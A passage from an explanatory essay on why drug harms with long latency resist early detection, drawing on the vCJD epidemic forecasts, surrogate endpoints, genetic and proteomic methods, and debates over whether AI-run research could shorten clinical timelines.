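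The test's assumptions are harder to justify for a new drug than for breast cancer. Doctors have watched breast cancer for generations and have some idea of when the last deaths occur, but they do not know this about a treatment that nobody took before last year. They also cannot rule out that cases will become more frequent, as happens with Lorvane after year eight.

Other methods try to estimate p from a curve that has not yet flattened by extending it beyond the end of the study. Tai, Wang and Wells (2024), in *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors*, describe a method from Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom. It compares how much the curve rose over its last two stretches and assumes that later rises will keep shrinking by the same ratio. If the cumulative incidence rose by two percentage points between years 5 and 10, and by one point between years 10 and 20, the method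 adds half a point for years 20 to 40, a quarter for years 40 to 80, and so on, for a total of one additional point.

The method depends on long latencies following one of the standard patterns in extreme value statistics. Tai and his co-authors note that even if they do, the estimate may not converge on the true share when follow-up is too short, although it should be closer than the unadjusted estimate. The method also needs a curve that has begun to flatten. After ten years of Lorvane, the latest stretch of the curve is much steeper than the one before, so extending the pattern gives no usable estimate.

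### The evidence in seeing no cases

Researchers often have no curve to extend, because nobody has fallen ill. If a drug causes a harm and the illness never occurs without it, the chance that N people will all still be free of it at time t is:

(1 − p × F(t))<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−N × p × F(t)</sup>

If a drug causes a harm that cannot appear until after a study ends, the study will find no cases of it, however many people are treated and however many will eventually be harmed. By Bayes' theorem, finding no cases is evidence of safety only if it is less likely with a harmful drug than with a safe one. Here it is certain with both, so it is no evidence that the drug is safe from that harm.

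In practice, nobody knows whether F(t) is zero. Suppose doctors think there is a 10% chance that a new drug causes cancer in 1% of users. If it does, they think the cancer is equally likely to be early, with many cases appearing within two years, or late, with none appearing before year five. A million people then take the drug for two years and have no more cancers than expected without it. This practically rules out the early cancer. Doctors had put the chance of late cancer at 5% and the chance that the drug was harmless at 90%, so the probability of harm is now 5/95, or 5.3%. If another 100 million people took the drug for two years with the same result, it would still be 5.3%. Only follow-up beyond year five could reduce it further.

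When F(t), the share of eventual cases that appear by time t, is small but above zero, treating more people does make a clean record more informative. If 1% of people will eventually be harmed and one in 100,000 of those cases appears by time t, the chance of seeing no cases is about 90% among a million people and about one in 22,000 among 100 million. How reassuring a clean record is therefore depends on what researchers already believe about latency, and they can learn little about latency from the record.

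### The forecasts for variant CJD

Variant CJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating meat from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002) estimated that about 750,000 infected cattle entered the British food supply between 1980 and 1996. Symptoms of BSE took five years on average to appear, but most cattle were slaughtered at two to two and a half years old, so only about one infected animal in five became a confirmed case.

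Most of the UK population may have eaten some of this meat. Exposure peaked around 1989 and was very low by the late 1990s. The epidemic therefore resembled a trial in which tens of millions of people began treatment within a few years of one another. If exposing more people could replace years of follow-up, researchers should soon have been able to forecast the epidemic's size.

Doctors recognised the disease in 1996. In January 1997, when doctors knew of 14 cases, the statistician Simon Cousens and his colleagues published a forecast in *Nature*. Cousens told reporters that so few cases ruled out the most catastrophic scenarios. But according to David Leff of the news service BioWorld, Cousens also said the cases were compatible with anything from hundreds to thousands more, and that a large epidemic remained possible.

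Ghani's team produced a series of forecasts as the deaths accumulated:

| Data up to the end of | UK deaths so far | Upper limit of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | over 1,000,000 |
| 1999 | 56 | about 140,000 |
| 2000 | 84 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | 104 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 121 | 540 |

The limits for 1997 and 1999 cover the whole epidemic, and the later ones cover only deaths still to come. The last three come from the team's 2003 paper, *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*. The upper limit fell by a factor of more than 1,800 in five years. Hardly any more people had eaten infected beef in that time, but the researchers had observed the same population for longer.

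The 23 deaths by the end of 1997 could have been a large part of a small epidemic or the first 0.002% of a million deaths. Roy Anderson, a member of the team, later told Prospect magazine that they had not known how infectious the meat was or how long the incubation period (the usual term for latency in infections) lasted. In the team's model, infectiousness largely determines p, and the incubation period determines F(t). The team generated about 15,000 scenarios that fitted the cases up to the end of 1999. Small epidemics generally had low infectiousness and short incubation periods, while large ones had high infectiousness and long, variable incubation periods. The team wrote that nothing could be learned about the incubation period from case numbers alone "until the epidemic has conclusively peaked".

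A second clue was that most patients were young, with a median age at death of 28 or 29. Their average age stayed the same as the epidemic went on. If older people had also been infected but took longer to fall ill, the average would have risen and many more cases would have followed. Older people had therefore probably been less susceptible or less exposed, which made the largest scenarios less plausible.

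Other teams made different assumptions and reached very different limits at about the same time. D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, found that the cases were consistent with anything from a few hundred to several million infections. But if millions of people were infected, the average incubation period had to be well beyond a human lifetime, and nearly all would die of something else first. The team therefore expected several thousand cases at most. Valleron's team, which assumed that children under 15 had been the most susceptible, predicted about 205 cases in total, with a 95% chance of no more than 403. Cousens was surprised that Valleron's team could be so certain, according to Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions*.

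Valleron's turned out to be the closest of these forecasts, but nobody could have known that from the case numbers alone. Peter Smith, who co-wrote a forecast of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, told The Independent that a clear picture might take up to four years to emerge.

Researchers also looked for infections directly, by testing tonsils and appendixes that surgeons had removed for other reasons. The first 3,170 samples, mostly appendixes, were all negative. The implications depended on how early in the incubation period the test could detect the disease. If it worked for the last three-quarters of the period, the result cut Ghani's upper limit from 140,000 cases to 80,000. If it worked only for the last half, the result added nothing, because even in a very large epidemic most infected people would not yet have tested positive.

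### What happened

The UK has had 178 cases of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, according to *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Deaths peaked in 2000, and the last patient died in 2016. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a review of recent developments, suggests that the epidemic may have stayed small because BSE does not pass easily from cattle to humans.

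Early forecasters could have guessed far too high or far too low. Taking the upper limit from 1997 as a prediction would have overestimated the number of cases more than 5,000-fold, while assuming that the 23 deaths by then were nearly the whole epidemic would have given about an eighth of the true number.

Forecasts quickly improved once deaths were falling. With data to the end of 2002, Ghani and colleagues could for the first time meaningfully estimate the average incubation period, at 12.6 years, although the confidence interval still ran from 8 to 35 years. They expected about 40 more deaths. Boëlle, Cesbron and Valleron (*Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young*, 2004) predicted a total of 172 cases, six fewer than the current figure.

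However, these forecasts applied only to people with one genotype. Everyone has two copies of the gene for the prion protein, which misfolds in this disease, and each copy is type M or type V at one point in the gene. About 40% of the UK population have two M copies, as did all the patients tested by then. People with other genotypes might have been resistant or might have had a much longer incubation period. In related diseases, people with one copy of each type have fallen ill 40 or even 50 years after infection. A flat curve for the whole population therefore did not rule out a second wave among the other 60%.

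In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) forecast a median of 390 further cases between 2010 and 2179, with a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000. Most of these would come from blood transfusions, many of which had not yet taken place, so latency was not the only reason the interval was so wide. They expected about 100 cases from food already eaten, with an interval of 11 to 220. Among people with the MM genotype, whose case curve had already flattened, they expected only one more case from food, and at most six. Among people with one copy of each variant (MV), they expected 91, with an interval of 1 to 210.

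Only about ten more people in the UK have died of the disease since then. The forecast runs to 2179, so it could still come true. But its most likely course included a second peak of roughly ten cases a year between 2020 and 2035, and there has been no sign of one.

Roberts and his colleagues have now updated the calculation. For the MM genotype, they put the average incubation period at 12.06 years, with a standard deviation of 3.41. The other genotypes have produced a single confirmed case, the patient who died in 2016, so p and F(t) remain almost as hard to separate for them as they were for everyone in 1997. The team tried average incubation periods from 2.5 to 75 years, and levels of risk from 0.5% to 100% of the MM level. They weighted each combination by the chance that it would produce exactly one case, in 2016, and none in any other year:

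weight = m × e<sup>−M</sup>

Here m is the number of cases the combination predicts for 2016, and M is the number it predicts for all years so far. The second factor is the earlier formula for the chance of seeing no cases, with M replacing N × p × F(t). Each further year without a case counts heavily against combinations that predict many cases by now, but hardly at all against those that predict them for the 2050s.

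The weighted average is 2.7 further cases, with a 48% chance of none and about a 5% chance of ten or more. These figures assume that incubation periods follow a log-normal curve. With a Cauchy curve, on which very long incubation periods are more common, the expected number rises to 6.6. The data cannot show which curve is right, because the two differ mainly in what they predict for future years. There is some reason not to rely on the log-normal curve, because when the team fitted it only to cases up to 2006, it predicted about seven later cases, and there were 18.

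In a deliberately pessimistic scenario, the other genotypes are nearly as susceptible as MM and have an average incubation period of about 45 years. This gives 65 further cases, peaking in the 2030s. It also implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but there had been none by September 2025.

That clean record is reassuring only if doctors would have recognised a case. Confirming variant CJD requires examining the brain after death. Two decades ago, pathologists did this in 70% to 80% of suspected CJD cases, but in recent years they have done it in fewer than 10%. The patient who died in 2016 had symptoms more typical of the ordinary form of CJD, so doctors could miss similar cases. If they have already missed four, the expected number of future cases rises to 4.9 with the log-normal curve and 17.9 with the Cauchy curve.

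## What could replace waiting

Forecasts of the variant CJD epidemic improved mainly because years went by. Premise 5 of the argument allows that something other than waiting could supply the missing information sooner. Any such substitute combines something researchers can observe now with an assumption that links it to later harm.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome they believe it predicts. Bone density has worked well as a surrogate. Trials of drugs for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, have traditionally counted fractures, which can take two to five years. The FDA (2025) now accepts the change in hip bone density after 24 months instead.

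In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a drug that makes bones denser will prevent fractures. They used data from 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial, they compared how much the drug raised hip density with how much it reduced fractures. Drugs that raised density more tended to prevent more fractures. The change in density after two years accounted for 73% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented spinal fractures, compared with 59% for the change after one year. Over two years, a drug had to raise density by about 1.4 percentage points more than placebo before researchers could confidently predict fewer spinal fractures.

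Testing the assumption required trials that had already counted fractures. The project took 12 years, according to *Why validating an endpoint took twelve years*, an article from the US think tank IFP, even though doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and the necessary trials already existed. Much of that time went on obtaining data on 160,000 patients from about 15 companies (figures from UCSF, where one of the project's leaders works). AI systems could plausibly speed up such work. But IFP expects a newly discovered marker could take several decades to validate under the current system, because researchers would first have to generate the data. If the marker is meant to predict a harm that takes ten years to appear, at least ten of those years would be follow-up.

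Bone density has also misled doctors, who used fluoride to treat osteoporosis for more than 30 years. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants:

| Fluoride compared with control | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gain in spine density | 8.1% | 16.1% |
| Relative risk of new spinal fractures (95% confidence interval) | 0.87 (0.51 to 1.46) | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.14) |
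| Relative risk of other new fractures (95% confidence interval) | 1.20 (0.68 to 2.10) | 1.85 (1.36 to 2.50) |

Fluoride greatly increased bone density, but it did not clearly prevent spinal fractures, and over four years it nearly doubled the risk of other fractures. The confidence interval for that risk at two years includes the four-year estimate of 1.85, so the harm may have been present from the start, with too few fractures to prove it.

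IFP explains that fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. It therefore regards fluoride as an exception and expects that today's animal tests of bone strength would stop such a drug before it reached patients. Vilaca and colleagues found some support for this view in odanacatib, which slows bone loss in an unusual way but prevented about as many fractures as expected from its effect on density. However, researchers recognised fluoride as an exception only after trials had counted fractures.

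Even an accurate surrogate covers only the outcome it predicts. Merck abandoned odanacatib because it increased the risk of strokes, which no bone scan could have revealed. The programme had enrolled more than 16,000 women, whereas IFP cites estimates that a trial based on bone density would need only 500 to 1,000. If a drug raised the share of patients who have a stroke from 2% to 3%, two groups of 8,000 would have about 160 and 240 strokes. That difference of 80 is well above the 20 or so by which chance typically changes it. Two groups of 500 would have about 10 and 15 strokes, and chance typically changes that difference of five by about five. Using a surrogate to prove a drug's benefit sooner can therefore make its harms harder to find.

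### Measuring many things at once

Researchers can guard against unexpected harm by measuring more than a drug's intended effect. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In a trial of 15,067 people, it raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL ("bad") cholesterol by 25%. But it also increased cardiovascular events by 25% and deaths by 58%, and the trial ended early, after a median follow-up of 550 days.

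In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) measured about 1,000 proteins in the trial's stored blood samples from 472 participants, taken before treatment and three months into it. A standard risk score, based on factors such as cholesterol and blood pressure, wrongly predicted a benefit, falling from 6.1% to 4.6% in patients on torcetrapib. A score based on nine proteins rose by 1.08 percentage points compared with patients not taking the drug. The actual increase in cardiovascular events was 1.2 points.

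That close match partly reflects which samples the team chose. About half came from people who later had a cardiovascular event or died, a much larger share than in the whole trial. Among the others, the score rose by only 0.52 points, so a random sample would probably have given a weaker warning. SomaLogic, which makes the protein test, paid for the analysis and employed four of its authors. Still, the score correctly showed increased risk after three months, and nobody had to know how torcetrapib caused harm. It worked because researchers had already linked those nine proteins to heart disease in other patients, so it would not have warned of a late cancer.

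### People exposed long ago

An older, similar treatment may already have the years of follow-up that a new one lacks. If thousands of people took the older drug 20 years ago, their medical records can reveal late harms immediately, assuming the new drug acts on the body in the same way. The Boston doctors who linked DES to cancer relied on exposures from about two decades earlier.

Old records can also contain evidence of harms that nobody looked for. *PCSK9 genetic variants and risk of type 2 diabetes* notes that researchers had completed many trials of statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, before they discovered that the drugs increase the risk of diabetes. The JUPITER trial drew attention to the problem in 2008, and researchers then pooled other trials and found the same effect. AI systems that routinely checked the records of every finished trial for every recorded illness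 might have found the increased risk sooner.

A person's genes can provide an even longer record. Most drugs act on proteins, and some people inherit a genetic variant that makes a protein less active, much as a drug would. Mendelian randomization compares people who have such a variant with people who do not. Parents pass on their variants at random, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial that began at conception. Daghlas and Gill (2023), in *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, list the assumptions:

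- The variant must affect the drug's target.
- It must not be associated with other causes of the disease, such as ancestry.
- It must influence the disease only through that target.

Suppose a variant blocks a protein a tenth as strongly as a new drug does, and carriers get a certain cancer 3% more often than other people. If each further tenth of blocking multiplies the risk by the same factor, the drug would multiply it by 1.03<sup>10</sup>, an increase of about 34%. A 3% effect is hard to detect, but researchers can make up for that by studying hundreds of thousands of people. More people can help here because a 60-year-old carrier has already had 60 years of exposure, so F(t) may be close to 1.

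Swerdlow, Preiss and colleagues (2015), in *HMG-coenzyme A reductase inhibition, type 2 diabetes, and bodyweight*, used this approach to study why statins cause diabetes. According to the summary in *Updated Understanding of the Crosstalk Between Glucose/Insulin and Cholesterol Metabolism*, each copy of a variant that mimics a statin raised the odds of type 2 diabetes by 2% in data on 223,463 people, and statins themselves raised the odds by 12% over an average of 4.2 years in trials with 129,170 participants. The variants would be expected to have a smaller effect, since *Human genetics suggests differing causal pathways from HMGCR inhibition* compares them to a low-dose statin. The agreement suggests that the diabetes results from blocking the intended target. However, the trials had already revealed the harm, so the genetic study explained it rather than predicting it.

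Genetic evidence came first for drugs that block PCSK9, a protein that affects LDL cholesterol. People with damaging variants in its gene had less LDL cholesterol and less heart disease, so companies developed drugs to imitate the effect. Daghlas and Gill mention one patient who had no working copy of the gene and no major health problems. This was encouraging, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, one healthy person can rule out only harms that would affect more than 95% of people.

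Genetic evidence failed to predict the harm from torcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* describes a Danish study that followed more than 10,000 people for up to 34 years. Genetic variants that make CETP less active were associated with fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019) attribute this harm to the drug's effects on something other than CETP. The variants could not reproduce those effects, so even 34 years of follow-up did not reveal them.

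Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, tried to fill this gap. They began with the 200 proteins that had changed in patients on torcetrapib and excluded those whose changes could be explained by the change in cholesterol. For 95 of the rest, they found genetic variants that alter the same protein and tested whether those variants affect any of 19 health outcomes. Six proteins affected blood pressure. The changes in four predicted the increase seen in the trial, and the changes in the other two predicted a decrease.

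Lower levels of PDE5A, one of the four, predicted higher blood pressure, yet sildenafil (Viagra), which blocks PDE5A, lowers blood pressure. Two other proteins predicted more diabetes, although torcetrapib had improved patients' control of their blood sugar. The researchers also already knew the trial's results, and without those results it would have been hard to tell the true warnings from the false ones.

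Both old records and genetics fail for treatments that resemble nothing in the past. *Common pitfalls in drug target Mendelian randomization and how to avoid them* (Gill, Dib and colleagues, 2024) explains that the genetic method cannot work if nobody knows a drug's target, if no suitable variant exists, or if the target belongs to a microbe. In severe Covid-19, the method correctly identified immune-system drugs that would help, but not antivirals. Fialuridine was an antiviral, so no human variant could have imitated its action on the hepatitis B virus. The first therapy based on a new kind of engineered cell would have neither former patients nor natural carriers to study.

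### Higher doses and participants closer to disease

A higher dose can make a harm appear sooner if the delay comes from the drug building up slowly. In the simple model of amiodarone described earlier, doubling the daily dose would cut the time to reach half the usual plateau from eight weeks to a little over three.

Raising the dose is a poor substitute for waiting when a cancer depends strongly on the length of exposure. Richard Peto estimated that, for lung cancer, a person would have to smoke about 2,000 cigarettes a day for 15 years to match the effect of 20 a day for 45 years. A higher dose also cannot shorten a delay that the drug does not control. If the daughters of women who took DES had to reach puberty before the cancer could develop, more DES would not have brought puberty on sooner.

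A high dose can also cause a harm that the normal dose does not. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) reanalysed a trial of 75 mg of fluoride a day. The rate of spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years as spine density rose to 1.2 g/cm², but was 52 at 1.6 g/cm². They thought lower doses might moderately reduce spinal fractures. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release form, which kept fluoride in the bones below the toxic level, reduced spinal fractures by about 70%. If researchers had used a high dose to predict the late effects of a low one, they might have rejected a useful treatment.

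Another option is to enrol people who are already close to the disease. If a cancer needs several changes in a cell, people who lack only one of them could develop it much sooner than people who lack three. The torcetrapib trial enrolled people with heart disease or diabetes, which helps explain why the investigators found the harm within two years of a trial planned to last about four and a half. In JUPITER, the statin group developed 28% more diabetes than the placebo group, and *Glycaemic Effects of Non-statin Lipid-Lowering Therapies* notes that the excess occurred mainly in people who already had risk factors.

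Testing a drug in people at high risk of a disease assumes that the drug affects them the same way it affects everyone else. This can fail if the participants are so close to the disease that they already have the change the drug causes. The drug then adds no further risk for them, and the trial will make it look safe for people without that change. A trial in high-risk people will also usually overestimate how many others the drug will harm.

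### Animals and tissue on chips

Rats live for only two or three years, so researchers can follow them from first exposure to old age. To apply the results to people, researchers have to assume that a disease that takes years to develop in a rat corresponds to one that takes decades in a human, and that both species respond to the drug in the same way. Rats are a good model for osteoporosis. They lose bone after surgeons remove their ovaries, much as women do after the menopause, and their response to a drug reliably predicts how patients will respond, as Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. But *Moving Mendelian Randomization From Traditional Risk Factors to Molecular Targets* cites an estimate that animal tests may predict as few as 19% of the serious side effects that emerge after a drug goes on sale. Animal tests also failed to reveal the danger of fialuridine.

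Organ chips, small devices that keep human cells alive in flowing fluid, avoid the problem of differences between animals and humans, but not the delay, because the cells presumably still age at about their normal speed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* suggested that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could learn a great deal from trillions of experiments on such chips. Such experiments could test a huge number of treatments, but adding more chips, like adding more patients, would not show what happens in year ten.

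### Simulating the body

The same participant proposed that a superintelligence might simulate biology from first principles and so run the equivalent of decades-long human trials. The participant expected that such a simulation could work without tracking every atom, just as weather forecasters use simplified models of the air instead of following each molecule.

Researchers can also predict some slow processes without watching them from start to finish. For example, a scientist who measures a few doublings of a slow-growing tumour can calculate how many years it will take to reach a detectable size. Some late harms may consist entirely of steps like this, each taking days or weeks. If so, researchers could measure every step within a few months and use a computer to calculate the result after ten years.

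Someone replied in the same discussion that biology has no first principles comparable to the physical laws used to model the weather. The body does obey physical laws, so simulation may still be possible, but small errors in the steps can produce large errors in the result. If a cancer needs five random changes and a model doubles the true probability of each, its estimate of the early risk will be 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, times too high.

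Leaving a step out of a simulation could be worse. Suppose someone in 1950 had simulated the effects of DES on unborn girls but left out how the hormones of puberty would later act on the altered cells. The simulation might have predicted that the daughters would stay healthy, and examining thousands of exposed five-year-olds would have seemed to confirm it.

Researchers would therefore have to compare a simulation's long-range predictions with what happened to real people. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* likewise argues that models used to support a drug's approval should be tested against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Researchers could run these tests on older drugs, so not every new drug would need decades of its own data. For example, they could give a model only what scientists knew about DES in 1950 or natalizumab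 in 2004 and check whether it predicts the harms that emerged later. They should also test it on drugs with long safety records, to make sure it doesn't predict harm from every drug.

Success on many such tests would be evidence that the model works. But it would be difficult to make the tests fair, because the medical literature used to train an AI already describes what DES did. There are also few well-documented late harms to test it on. If a model correctly predicted 20 out of 20, it could still miss up to 14% of similar harms, by the calculation behind the rule of three. And a good record on tablets would be weak evidence that the model works for a new kind of treatment that acts through different processes.

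In 2026, nobody could run this test on a simulated human body. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) reports that researchers are not close to building one. The near-term aim is a cell model that predicts the effects of a series of interventions, so that companies can discard weak drug ideas before working on them for years. At least one company is trying to model how cells change over time, according to GEN's *Virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*. Detailed simulation is still slow. Simulating 105 minutes in the life of one of the simplest known cells took six days on a graphics processor, about 80 times as long as the real cell takes.

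A superintelligence might overcome the limits on computing and discover steps that human scientists have missed. But it would still have no data on people ten years into a new kind of treatment, and, as Teslo argues, better models of the body depend on better data from human trials.

### Known and unknown harms

If researchers know which harm they are looking for, they can often shorten the wait. For a drug similar to one with a long record, a validated surrogate may replace several years of follow-up. Enrolling people at high risk of the harm may shorten the wait further. But researchers have to choose the surrogate and the participants with a particular harm in mind, so neither helps much with a harm nobody suspects.

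Other methods can search for many harms at once. Genetic studies can check a variant for links to hundreds of diseases, and researchers can examine every organ of a rat. Broad protein tests can reveal unexpected effects of a drug, and an accurate simulation could in principle reveal any harm. Any of these could lead a company to abandon a dangerous drug years before it would have made a patient ill.

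A clean result is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how many harms the method misses. Suppose doctors think there is a 10% chance that a new drug causes a serious late harm, and suppose the method never raises a false alarm. If it detects 19% of such harms, a clean result lowers the probability only to 8.3%. If it detects 86%, the probability falls to 1.5%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate only from treatments whose late harms have already appeared, and it may be much lower for a treatment unlike any of them.

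## Claims that AI-run research could shorten medical timelines

One of the best-known forecasts of rapid medical progress comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Several critics reply that human trials take too long for this. Amodei accepts that experiments on living bodies take time, so the dispute is mainly about how long each experiment has to run and how many have to be done one after another.

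### The forecasts

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such systems could make it possible to reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

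Amodei's main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. One example is CRISPR gene editing. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria have a CRISPR system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them all at once.

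He doesn't expect AI to make the experiments themselves instantaneous. Cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", he writes, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments several times to learn what they cannot deduce. (He calls the duration of an experiment its "latency", which is not the same as the latency of a harm.)

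For a drug that works very well, Amodei estimates about one year from start to finish, with "a few tries" before researchers get it right. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and argues that two months would have been enough. At one year per try, five tries take five years, which fits his forecast. But the vaccine trials could be short because they measured protection against an infection that was spreading quickly, and nobody could have been followed for more than nine months by the time of approval.

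The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Teslo quotes Amodei as suggesting there that trials "will take one year". In the transcript, however, Patel says "suppose it takes a year", and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Still, the figure is close to Amodei's own estimate from 2024.

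Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that new drugs often fail or cause serious harm. He expects AI to make drugs safer and more effective. He also wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulation or analysis in place of some slow experiments.

Amodei's latest statements are bolder. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported in September that he expected AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes a video that Anthropic made for investors in November, in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in "I think, less than a decade". A letter from Anthropic's founders more cautiously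 describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases.

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timescale impossible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reached the same conclusion in December because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and no algorithm can skip that testing.

The forecast could still come true with seven years of testing, since a drug that entered trials within three years could finish them within the decade. AI could also help shorten the recruitment and paperwork included in those seven years. But at the current speed there would be time for only one generation of treatments, with no chance to learn from its failures and try again.

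Even if Amodei is right about the pace of invention, treatments from a compressed century would have much shorter safety records than those from an ordinary one. If new treatments arrived evenly over 100 years, by the end they would have been in use for an average of 50 years, and 90% of them for at least ten. If the same treatments arrived evenly over ten years, the average would be five years, and none would have been in use for more than ten.

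### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Teslo argues that forecasts like Amodei's confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. Better design could raise that share, but patients' responses and side effects would still take time to appear.

Her main example is osteoporosis. Rats are such a good model for the disease that about 84% of late-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are infrequent and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

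This shows that a high success rate alone does not make a trial quick. But Amodei's argument also relies on the size of a drug's effect, and a drug can be almost certain to pass its trial yet prevent only a minority of fractures. Suppose 1% of untreated patients have a certain fracture each year. By the earlier formula for placebo-controlled trials, a one-year trial would need about 14,800 people per group to show that a drug prevents 30% of these fractures. If the drug prevented all of them, about 800 per group would be enough.

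Researchers could therefore show much sooner that a highly effective drug works, but the smaller trial would provide less evidence about its safety. If a harm affected none of the 14,800 people on the drug, the rule of three would put its risk below about 1 in 4,900 for that year. With 800 people, the limit would be about 1 in 270. Neither trial could detect a harm that begins in the second year.

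In the February Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei predicted that the "safety and efficacy" of many new drugs would be "really crisp and clear". Efficacy could be clear within a year if the disease progresses quickly and the drug stops it, but researchers could not rule out harms that take longer to appear unless they had some other way to predict them.

Long trials also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in the United States. For blood cancers, regulators accepted early surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay long, companies may produce many treatments for diseases where trials give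 quick results and few for slow ones such as ageing.

According to Transformer, an AI news outlet, Amodei wants trials to demand less of drugs that work very well, while Teslo wants more and faster small trials early in development, partly because AI needs human data to design better drugs. She recommends a system like Australia's, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Patients would get the first dose sooner, but a harm that appears ten years after that dose would still take ten years to appear.

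### Feedback from bodies

Psychologist Geoffrey Miller's Effective Altruism Forum post *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* prompted the proposals described earlier for simulating the body and experimenting on organ chips. Miller notes that developers could improve language models quickly because people can read and judge a model's answer within seconds. But feedback on a treatment for ageing would take years to decades and would have to cover thousands of possible side effects.

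One person replied that an AI could learn from animals that develop disease quickly. Some genetically modified zebrafish get cancer within two to four weeks, so researchers could test a treatment, learn from the result and try again more than ten times a year. This could speed up the search for treatments considerably, but researchers would still have to check whether people respond as the fish do. Another participant accepted that slow real-world experiments might be necessary, but expected them to take a decade at most.

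Miller overstates when he writes that there is no way to "rush" clinical trials, since faster enrolment could have shortened the RotaTeq vaccine trial considerably. His argument is much stronger for the time between a person's first dose and a late outcome. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, likewise told Transformer that researchers have no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

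Other delays in biology are easier to reduce. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* agrees that many of biology's limits are physical rather than computational, but looks for ways around them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, partly because researchers have to grow bacteria. The usual species, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes, while a salt-marsh species divides every 9.4 minutes. Switching to faster bacteria, or doing without them, could save a day or two per experiment. The essay leaves out clinical trials, where researchers can't make a similar switch because they have to study human patients.

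### A ceiling on parallel research

Even in research that involves no patients, there may be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up the work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results, since two teams doing the same research achieve little more than one. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

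Economists' standard models assume that technology can advance at any speed if the research effort is large enough. Trammell's model adds a limit based on "parallelization technology", his term for the technology for using many researchers and much equipment at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the supply of researchers and equipment.

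The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves once AI has automated research:

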